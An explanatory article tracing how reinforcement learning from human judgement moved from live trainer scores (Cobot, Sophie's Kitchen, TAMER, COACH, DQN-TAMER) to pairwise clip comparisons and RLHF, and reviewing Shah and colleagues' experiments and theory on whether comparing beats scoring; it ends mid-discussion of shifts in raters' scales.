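# Why deep reinforcement learning moved from live human scores to pairwise comparisons

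## Two ways to put human judgement into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated body, and receives a number called the reward after each action. It chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in every state of the environment. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. In the standard formulation, given in the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), this means maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

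Someone has to supply the reward that a reinforcement learning agent learns from. In an Atari game the programmer can use the score on the screen, but most useful tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and an agent can often score well on a rough function without doing what the programmer wanted. Alternatively, a person can judge the behaviour. In the 2000s researchers had people reward or punish an agent while it acted. Since 2017 the leading method in deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with large neural networks, has been to show people two short recordings and ask which is better.

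### A walking robot, trained twice

For a simulated robot with two legs, for example, the state consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the tilt of its trunk. An action is a set of motor commands, which the program issues twenty times a second. At the start of training, the legs twitch at random until the robot falls over.

Suppose a trainer watches the robot live, pressing a plus key when a foot swings forward and takes the weight, and a minus key when the trunk tips too far. Each press is a score, a judgement of one behaviour on a scale, and this kind of training is called interactive shaping. If she takes half a second to react, ten more motor commands have gone out before she presses a key, and the program has to work out which command she was judging.

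The simplest way to use the trainer's key presses is to treat each one as the reward and adjust the policy to collect more plusses. The robot can then learn only while she is present, because without her it receives no reward. Alternatively, the program can store her presses as examples and fit a function that predicts which key she would press for any state and action. A function trained to predict human judgements and used as the reward is called a reward model, and it can supply rewards when the trainer is absent.

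Now suppose the robot practises unobserved while the program saves recordings. Later a rater compares two clips, each a second or two long. In the clip on the left, the robot rushes forward and lands on its face. In the clip on the right, it shuffles half a step and stays upright. The rater picks the clip on the right, without scoring either. Suppose the current reward model gives the left clip a total of 3, because the robot moved fast before it fell, and the right clip a total of 1. The rater's choice contradicts that order, so the fitting procedure adjusts the model to lower the left total relative to the right. After several hundred such choices, the model's totals match most of the rater's answers. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's rewards for as long as the task takes. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback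 on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

### Three changes at once

The trainer who presses keys and the rater who watches clips differ in whether they give a score or a comparison, whether they judge live or afterwards, and whether their judgement is used directly as reward or through a reward model. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a rater could score a single recorded clip out of ten, or a trainer could watch two robots walking side by side and point to the better one while they moved.

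Some combinations are easier than others, though. A press of the plus key is already a number, so the program can use it as reward immediately. A choice between two clips doesn't give either clip a value, so the program needs a fitted function before it can learn much from the choice. Live comparison is also awkward, because the trainer has to follow two behaviours at once or remember one of them. This helps explain why the three changes tended to arrive together.

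The differences between the two methods also make it hard to tell which change caused an improvement. If the robot trained on clips walks better, the reason may be that people answer more consistently when they choose between clips than when they give scores. People may also have judged better because they could watch without hurrying, or the reward model may have helped by turning a few hundred judgements into millions of rewards. Only an experiment that varies one of these factors and holds the rest fixed can separate the explanations.

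### From Cobot to Deep TAMER

The early systems used live scores directly. *Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Users could type commands to reward or punish the agent. Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine options, such as introducing two users, changing the topic or staying silent. A reinforcement learning algorithm credited feedback to the most recent choice and passed it back to earlier ones. Over five months in 2000, Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments.

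In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which players taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. Players dragged the mouse to set a reward between −1 and 1, which they could send at any time while the robot kept acting. The learning algorithm treated these numbers like any other reward, although many players were using them to guide the robot towards its next action.

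TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns a model of the trainer's scores and uses it to choose the agent's actions. Knox and Stone introduced it in *TAMER* (2008) and described it more fully in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). They assume that the trainer's scores follow a hidden function H(s, a), which assigns a value to each action a in each state s. Each time the trainer gives a score, the program compares it with what its own estimate, Ĥ, predicted for the recent behaviour, and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. It makes no adjustment when she gives no score, because she may have stopped paying attention. When actions follow one another too fast for her to score each one, the program divides the credit for a score among the last few, in proportion to the probability that she was reacting to each. The agent then takes the action with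 the highest Ĥ(s, a). Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it does not add up the scores it expects later, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. In the walking example, she would punish a reckless lunge at once, so the program would not need to predict the fall.

Knox and Stone tested this on people who knew nothing about the algorithm, at least a quarter of whom could not program. Nine of them used live scores to train agents to play Tetris. Each trainer had two practice runs, and by the third game their agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. At the same stage, the best self-taught program in the comparison cleared 5 and the others had learned nothing. Some of those programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, while the TAMER agents stayed at roughly the same level. Most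 trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game, saying that they could not get the agent to play any better.

Learning a reward model cannot by itself be what set the 2017 work apart, because TAMER was already learning a model of human reward from scores nearly a decade earlier. Christiano and colleagues note that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired policy relatively quickly. TAMER's model, Ĥ, is arguably not quite a reward model in the later sense, because the agent follows it one action at a time. Knox and Stone write that H is not an exact replacement for a reward function, since it already defines a policy. But this difference proved easy to remove. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later variant, VI-TAMER, which sets the discount factor close to 1 and seeks the largest accumulated human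 reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

The use of comparisons came from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots. The goal was defined only for the whole swarm, so nobody could write a reward for an individual robot. Nobody could demonstrate the right behaviour either, and there were no accurate simulators. But an expert could still tell which of two behaviours came closer to the goal. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program fits a function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations a higher value, then searches for a new policy that scores well on this function and differs from those it has tried.

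Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag estimated that an expert could supply between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, which left little room for uninformative questions. In *APRIL* (2012), their program therefore chose each demonstration by the expected value of the expert's answer. The expert now compared each new demonstration only with the best so far. The program learned a competent policy on two standard test problems with a couple of dozen rankings.

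Both methods asked the expert to judge whole demonstrations. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead asked the expert to compare pairs of short runs from the same starting state, arguing that people find these easier to assess than complete solutions. Their program used the answers as evidence to estimate the policy the expert had in mind, without fitting a reward model. The experiments did not test whether people find short runs easier to assess, because the expert was another program, which compared each run with a policy the researchers had designed by hand.

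Christiano and colleagues combined these lines of research in June 2017, crediting Akrour's group with the general approach and Wilson's with the way of asking for judgements. They added deep neural networks, human raters and clips that could begin from different states. They moved away from direct human reward because a deep reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than any trainer can sit through.

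Live scoring moved to deep networks at almost the same time. In September 2017, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep network and trained an agent to play an Atari bowling game from 15 minutes of live feedback.

| Work | Judgement | Timing | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isbell and colleagues (Cobot) | Score | Live | Uses it as reward |
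| Thomaz and colleagues (Sophie's Kitchen) | Score | Live | Uses it as reward |
| Knox and Stone (TAMER) | Score | Live | Fits a model of the scores and takes the action with the highest prediction |
| Akrour and colleagues (2011 and 2012) | Comparison of whole demonstrations | Afterwards | Fits a value for whole demonstrations and searches for better policies |
| Wilson and colleagues | Comparison of short runs | Afterwards | Estimates the policy that the expert has in mind |
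| Christiano and colleagues | Comparison of clips | Afterwards | Fits a reward model and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on it |
| Warnell and colleagues (Deep TAMER) | Score | Live | Fits a deep network to the scores and takes the action with the highest prediction |

In every row, scores are given live and comparisons are made afterwards. No two of these systems differ only in the form of judgement. Cobot, for example, had a linear policy and worked in a chat room, while the agents of 2017 had deep networks and controlled simulated robots. Sophie's Kitchen and TAMER come closest to differing in only one way, since both use live scores but only TAMER models them. Their tasks also differ, though, and TAMER's agent ignores future rewards, unlike the one in Sophie's Kitchen.

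Research on live scores continued alongside work on comparisons. Two years after both 2017 papers, Zhang and colleagues treated live evaluative feedback and preferences between recorded behaviours as separate, current lines of research, each with results on hard tasks. In 2021, *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* extended TAMER, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reviewed the wider field of interactive training.

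The comparison method is widely used today mainly because of language models. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that pairwise choices have become so common in RLHF that people often take the name to mean reinforcement learning from human preferences.

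## What people mean when they reward an agent live

Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen both fed people's rewards straight into a standard learning algorithm. This makes sense only if a person's reward behaves like an environment's reward, which is a fixed function of state and action. A robot should get the same reward whenever it takes the same action in the same state. The reward should be for the action it has just taken and should not depend on how well it has been doing lately. The score in a video game meets these conditions. Thomaz and colleagues built Sophie's Kitchen to find out whether people's rewards meet them too.

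### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

Sophie, the simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and baking tray start on the shelf. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object, and she can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake, she has to mix the ingredients in the bowl, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006), lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. If Sophie makes a disastrous mistake, such as putting the eggs in the oven, she receives a reward of −1 and starts again.

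Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action the program pauses briefly so that the player can respond. It then reads the reward r and updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state Sophie has reached, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor is 0.75, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate, is 0.3. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and a player sends a reward of 1 when Sophie adds flour to the bowl. The estimate for that action rises to 0.3. On the next attempt, the estimate for the preceding action rises to about 0.07 (0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3), even if the player sends nothing. Over many attempts, the estimates for earlier actions rise too.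 But a reward changes what Sophie does in a state only when she returns to it, so the player usually sees no immediate reaction.

Eighteen people played, and they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie baked at the end. The researchers told them they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions. Players dragged the mouse up for praise and down for punishment, and they could click on an object to show that the feedback was about it. The program recorded these clicks for the researchers to study, but the learning algorithm treated every reward the same way. All but one player taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

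### Rewards for the next action

Many players used the object rewards to show Sophie what to do next. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of these rewards concerned the object she had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 players gave a positive reward to the empty bowl or the empty tray while Sophie faced the shelf where both start. A player who wants a cake has no reason to praise her for leaving them there, so the reward makes sense only as a request to pick the object up.

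Q-learning cannot use a reward as a request for a future action. If Sophie has just turned from the table to the shelf and the player rewards the bowl, the program applies the reward to the turn. Sophie becomes more likely to turn to the shelf in future, but no more likely to pick up the bowl. Several players noticed that the object rewards "didn't seem to be working", and many stopped using them as the session went on.

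This evidence shows that many people want to guide an agent as well as judge it, even after hearing that their messages are only feedback. But it comes entirely from rewards that players attached to an object, and the option to click on an object may have encouraged them to point at things. It therefore does not show how often an ordinary press of a plus key is meant as a request.

The researchers then gave players a separate way to guide Sophie. Before she acted, a player could right-click on an object, and the program then chose among the actions that involved it. In a second user study, Thomaz and colleagues found that learning improved significantly on several measures, with Sophie needing fewer actions and failing less often.

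A warning before an action can be particularly useful because it can let a robot learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of a child or a dog that is scolded for what it is evidently about to do. The paper describes a version of TAMER, tested on a humanoid robot called Nexi, that accepts feedback on intended actions as well as past ones.

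None of these researchers tested whether people would behave differently if they chose between two recorded clips, so any answer has to come from reasoning about the method. Clips should prevent this confusion between requests and judgements, because the behaviour is already over when the rater sees it and she has no next action to influence. But a rater who wants the robot to pick up the bowl also can't ask for it. She has to wait until a clip happens to show the robot doing so.

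### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of their session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that players gave more praise because Sophie was improving.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped punishing her because punishment appeared to do nothing. A person who scolds a dog expects it to stop, but punishment changed Sophie's behavior only when she next reached the same state.

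Thomaz later changed the program so that Sophie responded to punishment by reversing her last action where possible, such as putting down an object she had just picked up. Ninety-seven people played the two versions online. Sophie failed less often when she could reverse her actions, 4.37 times on average compared with 6.94. If the second explanation is right, players should have punished Sophie more often in this version. But Thomaz reports how well Sophie learned, not whether the balance of praise and punishment changed, so the experiment doesn't settle why people give so much praise.

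Players may also have given more positive rewards because they used them to guide Sophie, for example by rewarding the empty bowl to get her to pick it up. They would do this most at the start, when she knows least. The published percentage combines guidance with feedback, so it cannot separate this explanation from the other two. The study also had only 18 people, one task and one learning algorithm. Players might be less inclined to encourage a faster or less humanlike agent.

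Too much praise matters because a reinforcement learner adds up rewards. Suppose a player gives Sophie 0.5 for picking up the bowl and −0.2 for putting it down again. With the discount factor of 0.75, repeating the two actions forever is worth 0.8. A reward of 1 for a finished cake, 28 actions away, is worth only about 0.0004 at the start. Unless the player also rewards enough of the steps in between, Sophie does better by repeating the two bowl actions. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) call this a positive reward cycle and cite earlier research in which treating human feedback as reward often produced one. They note that a trainer must avoid such loopholes in her rewards, which restricts how she can teach. TAMER avoids these cycles because its agent does not add up future scores.

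If the rater compares two clips instead, her general tendency to praise has no effect, because she can choose only one as better whether she thinks both are wonderful or both are poor. Cycles are harder to rule out, because choices between clips of equal length show which clip should have the higher total reward, but not where zero lies on the reward scale. If the fitted reward model gives a small positive reward at every step, and the task ends when the agent succeeds, the agent can still gain by delaying success. The positive rewards would then come from how the programmer set the scale, not from a generous trainer.

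### Why feedback rose in the kitchen and faded in the chat room

Players in Sophie's Kitchen sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an article on the same experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal write that they had expected the rate to fall, because Cobot's users had given less feedback over time.

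*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) gives the fullest figures for Cobot. In five months of training, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, about 20 for every reward or punishment it received. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments, while one, called User M in the paper, gave 594. Cobot also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as feedback, but gave them less weight than explicit commands.

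Cobot learned what some of its users liked, even though its average reward fell over the five months. In most reinforcement learning experiments, such a fall would mean that the agent was getting worse. User M, for example, enjoyed roll calls, a word game in which one person announces a phrase and everyone who agrees joins in. The policy Cobot learned for User M chose a roll call with probability 0.99, yet User M gave less and less feedback over the same period.

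Isbell and colleagues offer two reasons for the decline. Users' tastes changed, because they valued novelty and could tire of something they had enjoyed at first. Also, once Cobot was behaving as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The learning algorithm receives fewer rewards in both cases, even though a bored user wants Cobot to change its behaviour and a satisfied user wants it to carry on.

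Thomaz and colleagues think that players in the kitchen gave more feedback over time because they gradually realised it was working. Sophie explores almost at random at first, and her progress shows only when she starts again after a failure. Several players said that she learned in stages and that they sent more rewards once they saw an improvement. This timing suits Q-learning poorly, because it benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

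The two studies also took place under different conditions. Each player in the kitchen watched one agent during a single session, with a clear goal and a payment that depended on the result. Cobot's users were volunteers who had come to the chat room to talk to other people. Cobot acted only every few minutes, so a user had to notice the action in a busy conversation and decide it was worth a command. Users had no task to complete, and over five months they had plenty of time to get bored.

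The two results may not conflict. A trainer might give more feedback while she can see it helping and less once the agent is good enough. Players in the kitchen experiment stopped when they thought Sophie had learned enough, so it covers little of the period when a satisfied trainer would give less feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also report the trend only for the first three quarters of each session. Most of the Tetris trainers in the TAMER experiments had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game, which would also fit this explanation. But none of these experiments follows the same people through both periods.

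With recorded clips, the program controls when the rater gives feedback, and the rater responds by choosing a clip, so there is no silence to interpret. A rater who is pleased with the agent can still say which of two clips is better. Comparisons don't solve the problem of changing tastes, because a person whose taste has changed ranks the same two behaviours differently whichever method is used. If User M had grown tired of roll calls in July, he or she would have started to prefer other clips, and the choices made in May would have become out of date.

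### Which action a late key press belongs to

Sophie's program paused after each action, so players had time to respond. Many agents cannot pause between actions. Suppose the walking robot's foot slips on command 100 and the trainer presses the minus key half a second later, during command 110. By then the robot may be recovering its balance, and a program that applies the minus to command 110 will discourage the recovery.

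MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so when the minus arrives at command 110, the trainer could be judging any command from 94 to 106. TAMER spreads the credit over such a window. In their own experiments with a wheeled robot, MacGlashan and colleagues instead assumed a fixed delay of six decisions, about 0.2 seconds, and also gave some credit to earlier decisions.

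*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a program ignores the delay. The agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The environment gave it a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 for every step. A second program simulated a human observer, scoring each move +1 if it brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 if it did not. This feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1.

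Delay does the most damage when good and bad moves alternate. If the agent keeps taking one step towards the goal and then one step back, feedback that arrives one step late lands on the opposite kind of move, so the agent receives praise for stepping back. Under these probabilities, 60% of the feedback has the wrong sign for the move it lands on. If good and bad moves were equally common and came in random order, only 35% would have the wrong sign, so the feedback would still point in the right direction on average, though less reliably.

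Arakawa and colleagues compared several learners, including a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates, and the same network with the observer's feedback added to the environment's reward. Adding the feedback helped when there was no delay. With delay, the network performed about as well as plain DQN. They also write that feedback can have "totally 'negative' effects" on existing algorithms that ignore delay. Their maze results, as they describe them, support the weaker conclusion that delayed feedback stopped helping the agent but did not clearly make it worse than an agent without feedback.

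Their own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps the two sources apart. One network, Q, estimates future reward from the environment, and another, H, predicts the observer's feedback. The program spreads each piece of feedback evenly over the last few moves, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

where the weight α_h shrinks at every step, so that the agent relies on the observer at first and on the environment later. This method did best in the maze and in a second task, in which a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. It worked even though the learner assumed that each of the three delays was equally likely, which was wrong. It also went on improving when the observer stopped after 30 episodes, while an agent trained by Deep TAMER, which learns only from human feedback, stopped making progress.

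These results show that a program can learn from late feedback if it accounts for the delay. But the observer was a program that never misjudged a move, and the researchers chose the probabilities of delay. They also trained a small robot car with a human observer, using a camera to read approval or disapproval from the person's face. The camera software confused the two about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to navigate a maze. DQN-TAMER also had the advantage of a correct reward from the environment, which many tasks don't provide.

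Allowing for delay also makes it harder to allow for guidance. A program that corrects for late key presses by crediting every reward to an earlier action will credit the wrong action when the trainer meant the reward as a request for a later one, however accurately it has measured the trainer's reaction time.

Recorded clips remove the uncertainty about reaction time. The rater can watch both clips to the end and take as long as she likes to choose. Her choice applies to the whole of each clip and doesn't identify the moment that decided it. A clip of one or two seconds contains 20 to 40 motor commands, more than the 13 or so that a late key press might concern, so the program has to combine many choices to find the important moments. However, the actions the rater saw are known exactly, so a slow answer cannot be attributed to an action outside the clip.

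### Praise that depends on what the agent did before

People may also judge the same action differently as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having online workers train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

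Each worker saw three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour. The first step of this last walk was the same for everyone. Workers who had seen a bad dog took the step as an improvement and mildly praised it, giving it 9.8 on average. Those who had seen an alright dog punished it with an average of −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog with −10.8.

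The evidence that the step earned praise is weaker than the evidence that it earned punishment, because the average of 9.8 was only just statistically significant. The dog's behaviour was also fixed in advance, whatever the worker did with the slider. The alright dog had already taken the same detour twice, so some of the punishment may reflect annoyance that it would not learn. Even so, the first group clearly differed from the other two, and no fixed function of state and action can produce that difference.

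MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average value of the actions the agent currently takes in state s, weighted by how often it takes them. Suppose shuffling has a value of 1 for the walking robot, stepping 2 and striding 3. If the robot nearly always shuffles, a step has an advantage of about 1 and deserves praise. Once it nearly always steps, the advantage of a step is close to 0 and the trainer can stop responding. Once it nearly always strides, a step has an advantage of about −1. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) uses the term diminishing returns for the way praise fades once a habit is established. This may explain why Cobot's satisfied users fell silent, although MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may also give less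 feedback because they are tired.

An algorithm that treats each score as a measurement of a fixed value can go wrong when the trainer starts giving less praise. To demonstrate this, MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train the wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still with many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large score. Later the robot saw both objects and correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward. The trainer had meant the reward as approval, but it was less than the program had predicted, so the program lowered its estimate for staying still until it fell below the estimate for moving forward. Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an advantage, so any positive reward makes the action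 more likely.

Showing the rater two clips side by side should reduce this problem, because she can compare them directly. She does not need to remember how the robot walked yesterday to see that a step is better than a shuffle, and she can make the same choice early or late in the robot's training. Her idea of good walking may still change over time. At first she may prefer any robot that stays upright, however slowly it moves, but after a week of upright robots she may prefer a fast one that stumbles, and so reverse her choice between the same two clips.

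## Scores and comparisons as measurements

If a rater changes her mind about what good walking looks like, her answers will change whether she scores clips or compares them. Scores otherwise seem to carry more information. If she gives one clip 3 out of 10 and another 7, her scores show that she prefers the second clip and by how much. If she only picks the second clip, her answer shows the preference but not its size. A whole-number score out of 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no.

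*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) sets out this argument formally before testing it. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about the thing being estimated. Turning a person's scores into a list of which items beat which is a kind of processing, so anyone who could have collected scores would seem to do worse by collecting comparisons.

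The argument assumes that people compare two things by scoring each one mentally and checking which score is higher. Suppose a rater does this, and each mental score differs from her real opinion by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores contains both errors, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. Her choice would then be no more accurate than one computed from her written scores. But she might instead watch the two clips together, notice that only one robot falls, and choose without scoring either clip. Her error could then be much smaller.

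Researchers can test whether people compare two things by scoring each one. They can ask some people for scores and others for comparisons, turn the scores into comparisons, and count the mistakes in each set. If people do compare by scoring, the two sets should contain about the same number of mistakes.

### Seven tasks, two ways of asking

Shah and colleagues ran seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers, paid 20 cents each, to either score items or compare them. Scorers typed a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the higher value. Five tasks had correct answers: the area of a circle, a person's age, the distance between two American cities, the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph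 and the frequency of a piano note. The other two asked for opinions on advertising taglines and on how relevant an image was to a search for "Internet".

The researchers turned scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was larger, counting a tie as half an error. For the two opinion tasks, they counted how often workers disagreed with one another.

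In the 2014 figures, comparing had lower error than scoring in all seven tasks and was always faster. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gave different figures for the same tasks. Scoring had the lower error for taglines, and the gap for city distances shrank from 29 percentage points to 3. Each cell below gives the figure for comparing, then the figure for scoring.

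| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2014 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s | 316 s / 525 s |
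| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 66 s / 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s | 105 s / 185 s |

Even the revised errors are evidence against the idea that people compare two things by scoring each one. For circles and piano notes, direct comparisons contained far fewer mistakes than converted scores. Differences between generous and severe scorers cannot explain this, because each conversion used two answers from the same person. Rounding may explain some of the gap. A worker who types 40 for the ages in two photographs is counted as making half an error, although she might have picked the older person correctly if asked to compare them.

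The tagline and image tasks are the most like judging an agent, since both depend on what people think is good. In the 2014 figures, comparing was better by only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for images. In the revised figures, it was 2 points worse for taglines and 4 points better for images. The "error" in these two tasks is also only disagreement, and two people can disagree about a tagline without either being careless.

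The times are for whole tasks rather than single answers. If each item appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared items gave half as many answers as those who scored them. In the 2015 figures, most of the workers who compared took between 44% and 60% of the scorers' time, so one comparison may have taken about as long as one score.

None of the seven tasks involved judging behaviour. A worker can keep looking at a photograph while deciding, but a walking robot keeps moving, and a rater who compares two clips may have to remember the first while watching the second. The experiments therefore show that comparing can be more accurate than scoring, but not that this holds for recordings of an agent.

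### How much less noise comparisons need

Even if people make fewer mistakes when comparing items than when scoring them, each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so scores could still give better estimates overall. Shah and colleagues studied this trade-off with a simple model in which each of d items has a hidden quality. A score is the item's quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. A person comparing two items picks the first if its quality minus the second's, plus a random error with standard deviation σ_o, is positive. This rule is the Thurstone model, named after the psychologist who proposed it in 1927.

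Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over the items or over all possible pairs. The researchers asked how large the average squared error in an item's estimated quality would be, using the best possible method on the hardest possible set of qualities. For scores the answer is exact:

risk per item = d σ_c² / n

With 10 clips and 100 scores, each clip receives 10 scores, and averaging them leaves a squared error of σ_c²/10. For comparisons, Shah and colleagues proved only that the risk lies between two limits, provided n is large enough:

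0.0008 κ × d σ_o² / n ≤ risk per item ≤ (5/κ²) × d σ_o² / n

The quantity κ depends on how much the items can differ in quality. If qualities lie between −B and B, two items can differ by at most 2B. κ is the probability that a person picks the better of two items that far apart, multiplied by the probability that she picks the worse. It cannot exceed 1/4, the value it would have if she were guessing.

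The risk has the same form for scores and comparisons, so which is better depends on how noisy each is, not on the number of judgements or items. The theorem identifies the better method only when the noise levels are very different. Since κ is at most 1/4, the factor 5/κ² is at least 80. Comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if 80σ_o² is less than σ_c², which means that their noise must be below about one ninth of the scores' noise. When B equals σ_o, κ falls to about 0.022 and the noise of comparisons must be below about one hundredth of the scores' noise. The theorem guarantees that scores are better only if comparisons are more than 70 times as noisy.

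Most real cases probably fall between these limits, where only data can show which method is more accurate. The upper limit is also very conservative. In the 2015 paper's simulations, B and σ_o were both 1, and for well-chosen sets of pairs the total squared error was at most about 9 times d²/n, while the theorem would have allowed about 10,000 times. With a factor of 9, comparisons would be more accurate once their noise fell below a third of the scores' noise. Shah and colleagues write that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants.

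They also estimated the true values in three of the tasks, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and fitting the matching model to their answers. On spelling mistakes, scores had a squared error of 0.350 and comparisons 0.358, a difference much smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons had lower errors on piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330). Before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, which gave the comparison estimates a scale that can't be recovered from comparisons alone.

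Comparisons also put the items in a better order in all three tasks, but the result for distances is doubtful. The order estimated from scores had a rank correlation with the truth of 0.085, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation, which corresponds to about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. This fits the 46% error that Shah and colleagues reported for scores in 2014, but is hard to reconcile with the 20% they reported in 2015. The 2015 paper repeats the estimates unchanged.

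They advise collecting a small sample of both scores and comparisons on items with known answers, and measuring the noise in each before choosing between them. Anyone training an agent from human judgement usually lacks known answers, because a programmer who could specify the right score for a clip would not need a rater. Simulated tasks with a known reward are an exception, and Christiano and colleagues used them to test training on comparisons against training on true scores.

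### A shift of scale and a shift of standard

The Thurstone model treats every error as random, but a person's scores can also change systematically. Suppose that on Monday a rater scores a clip of a shuffling robot at 4 and a clip of a striding robot at 6. By Friday she is stricter and takes 3 points off everything, so she would score the same clips at 1 and 3, though she still prefers the striding robot. This is a shift of scale, a change in how a person maps the same opinion onto numbers.

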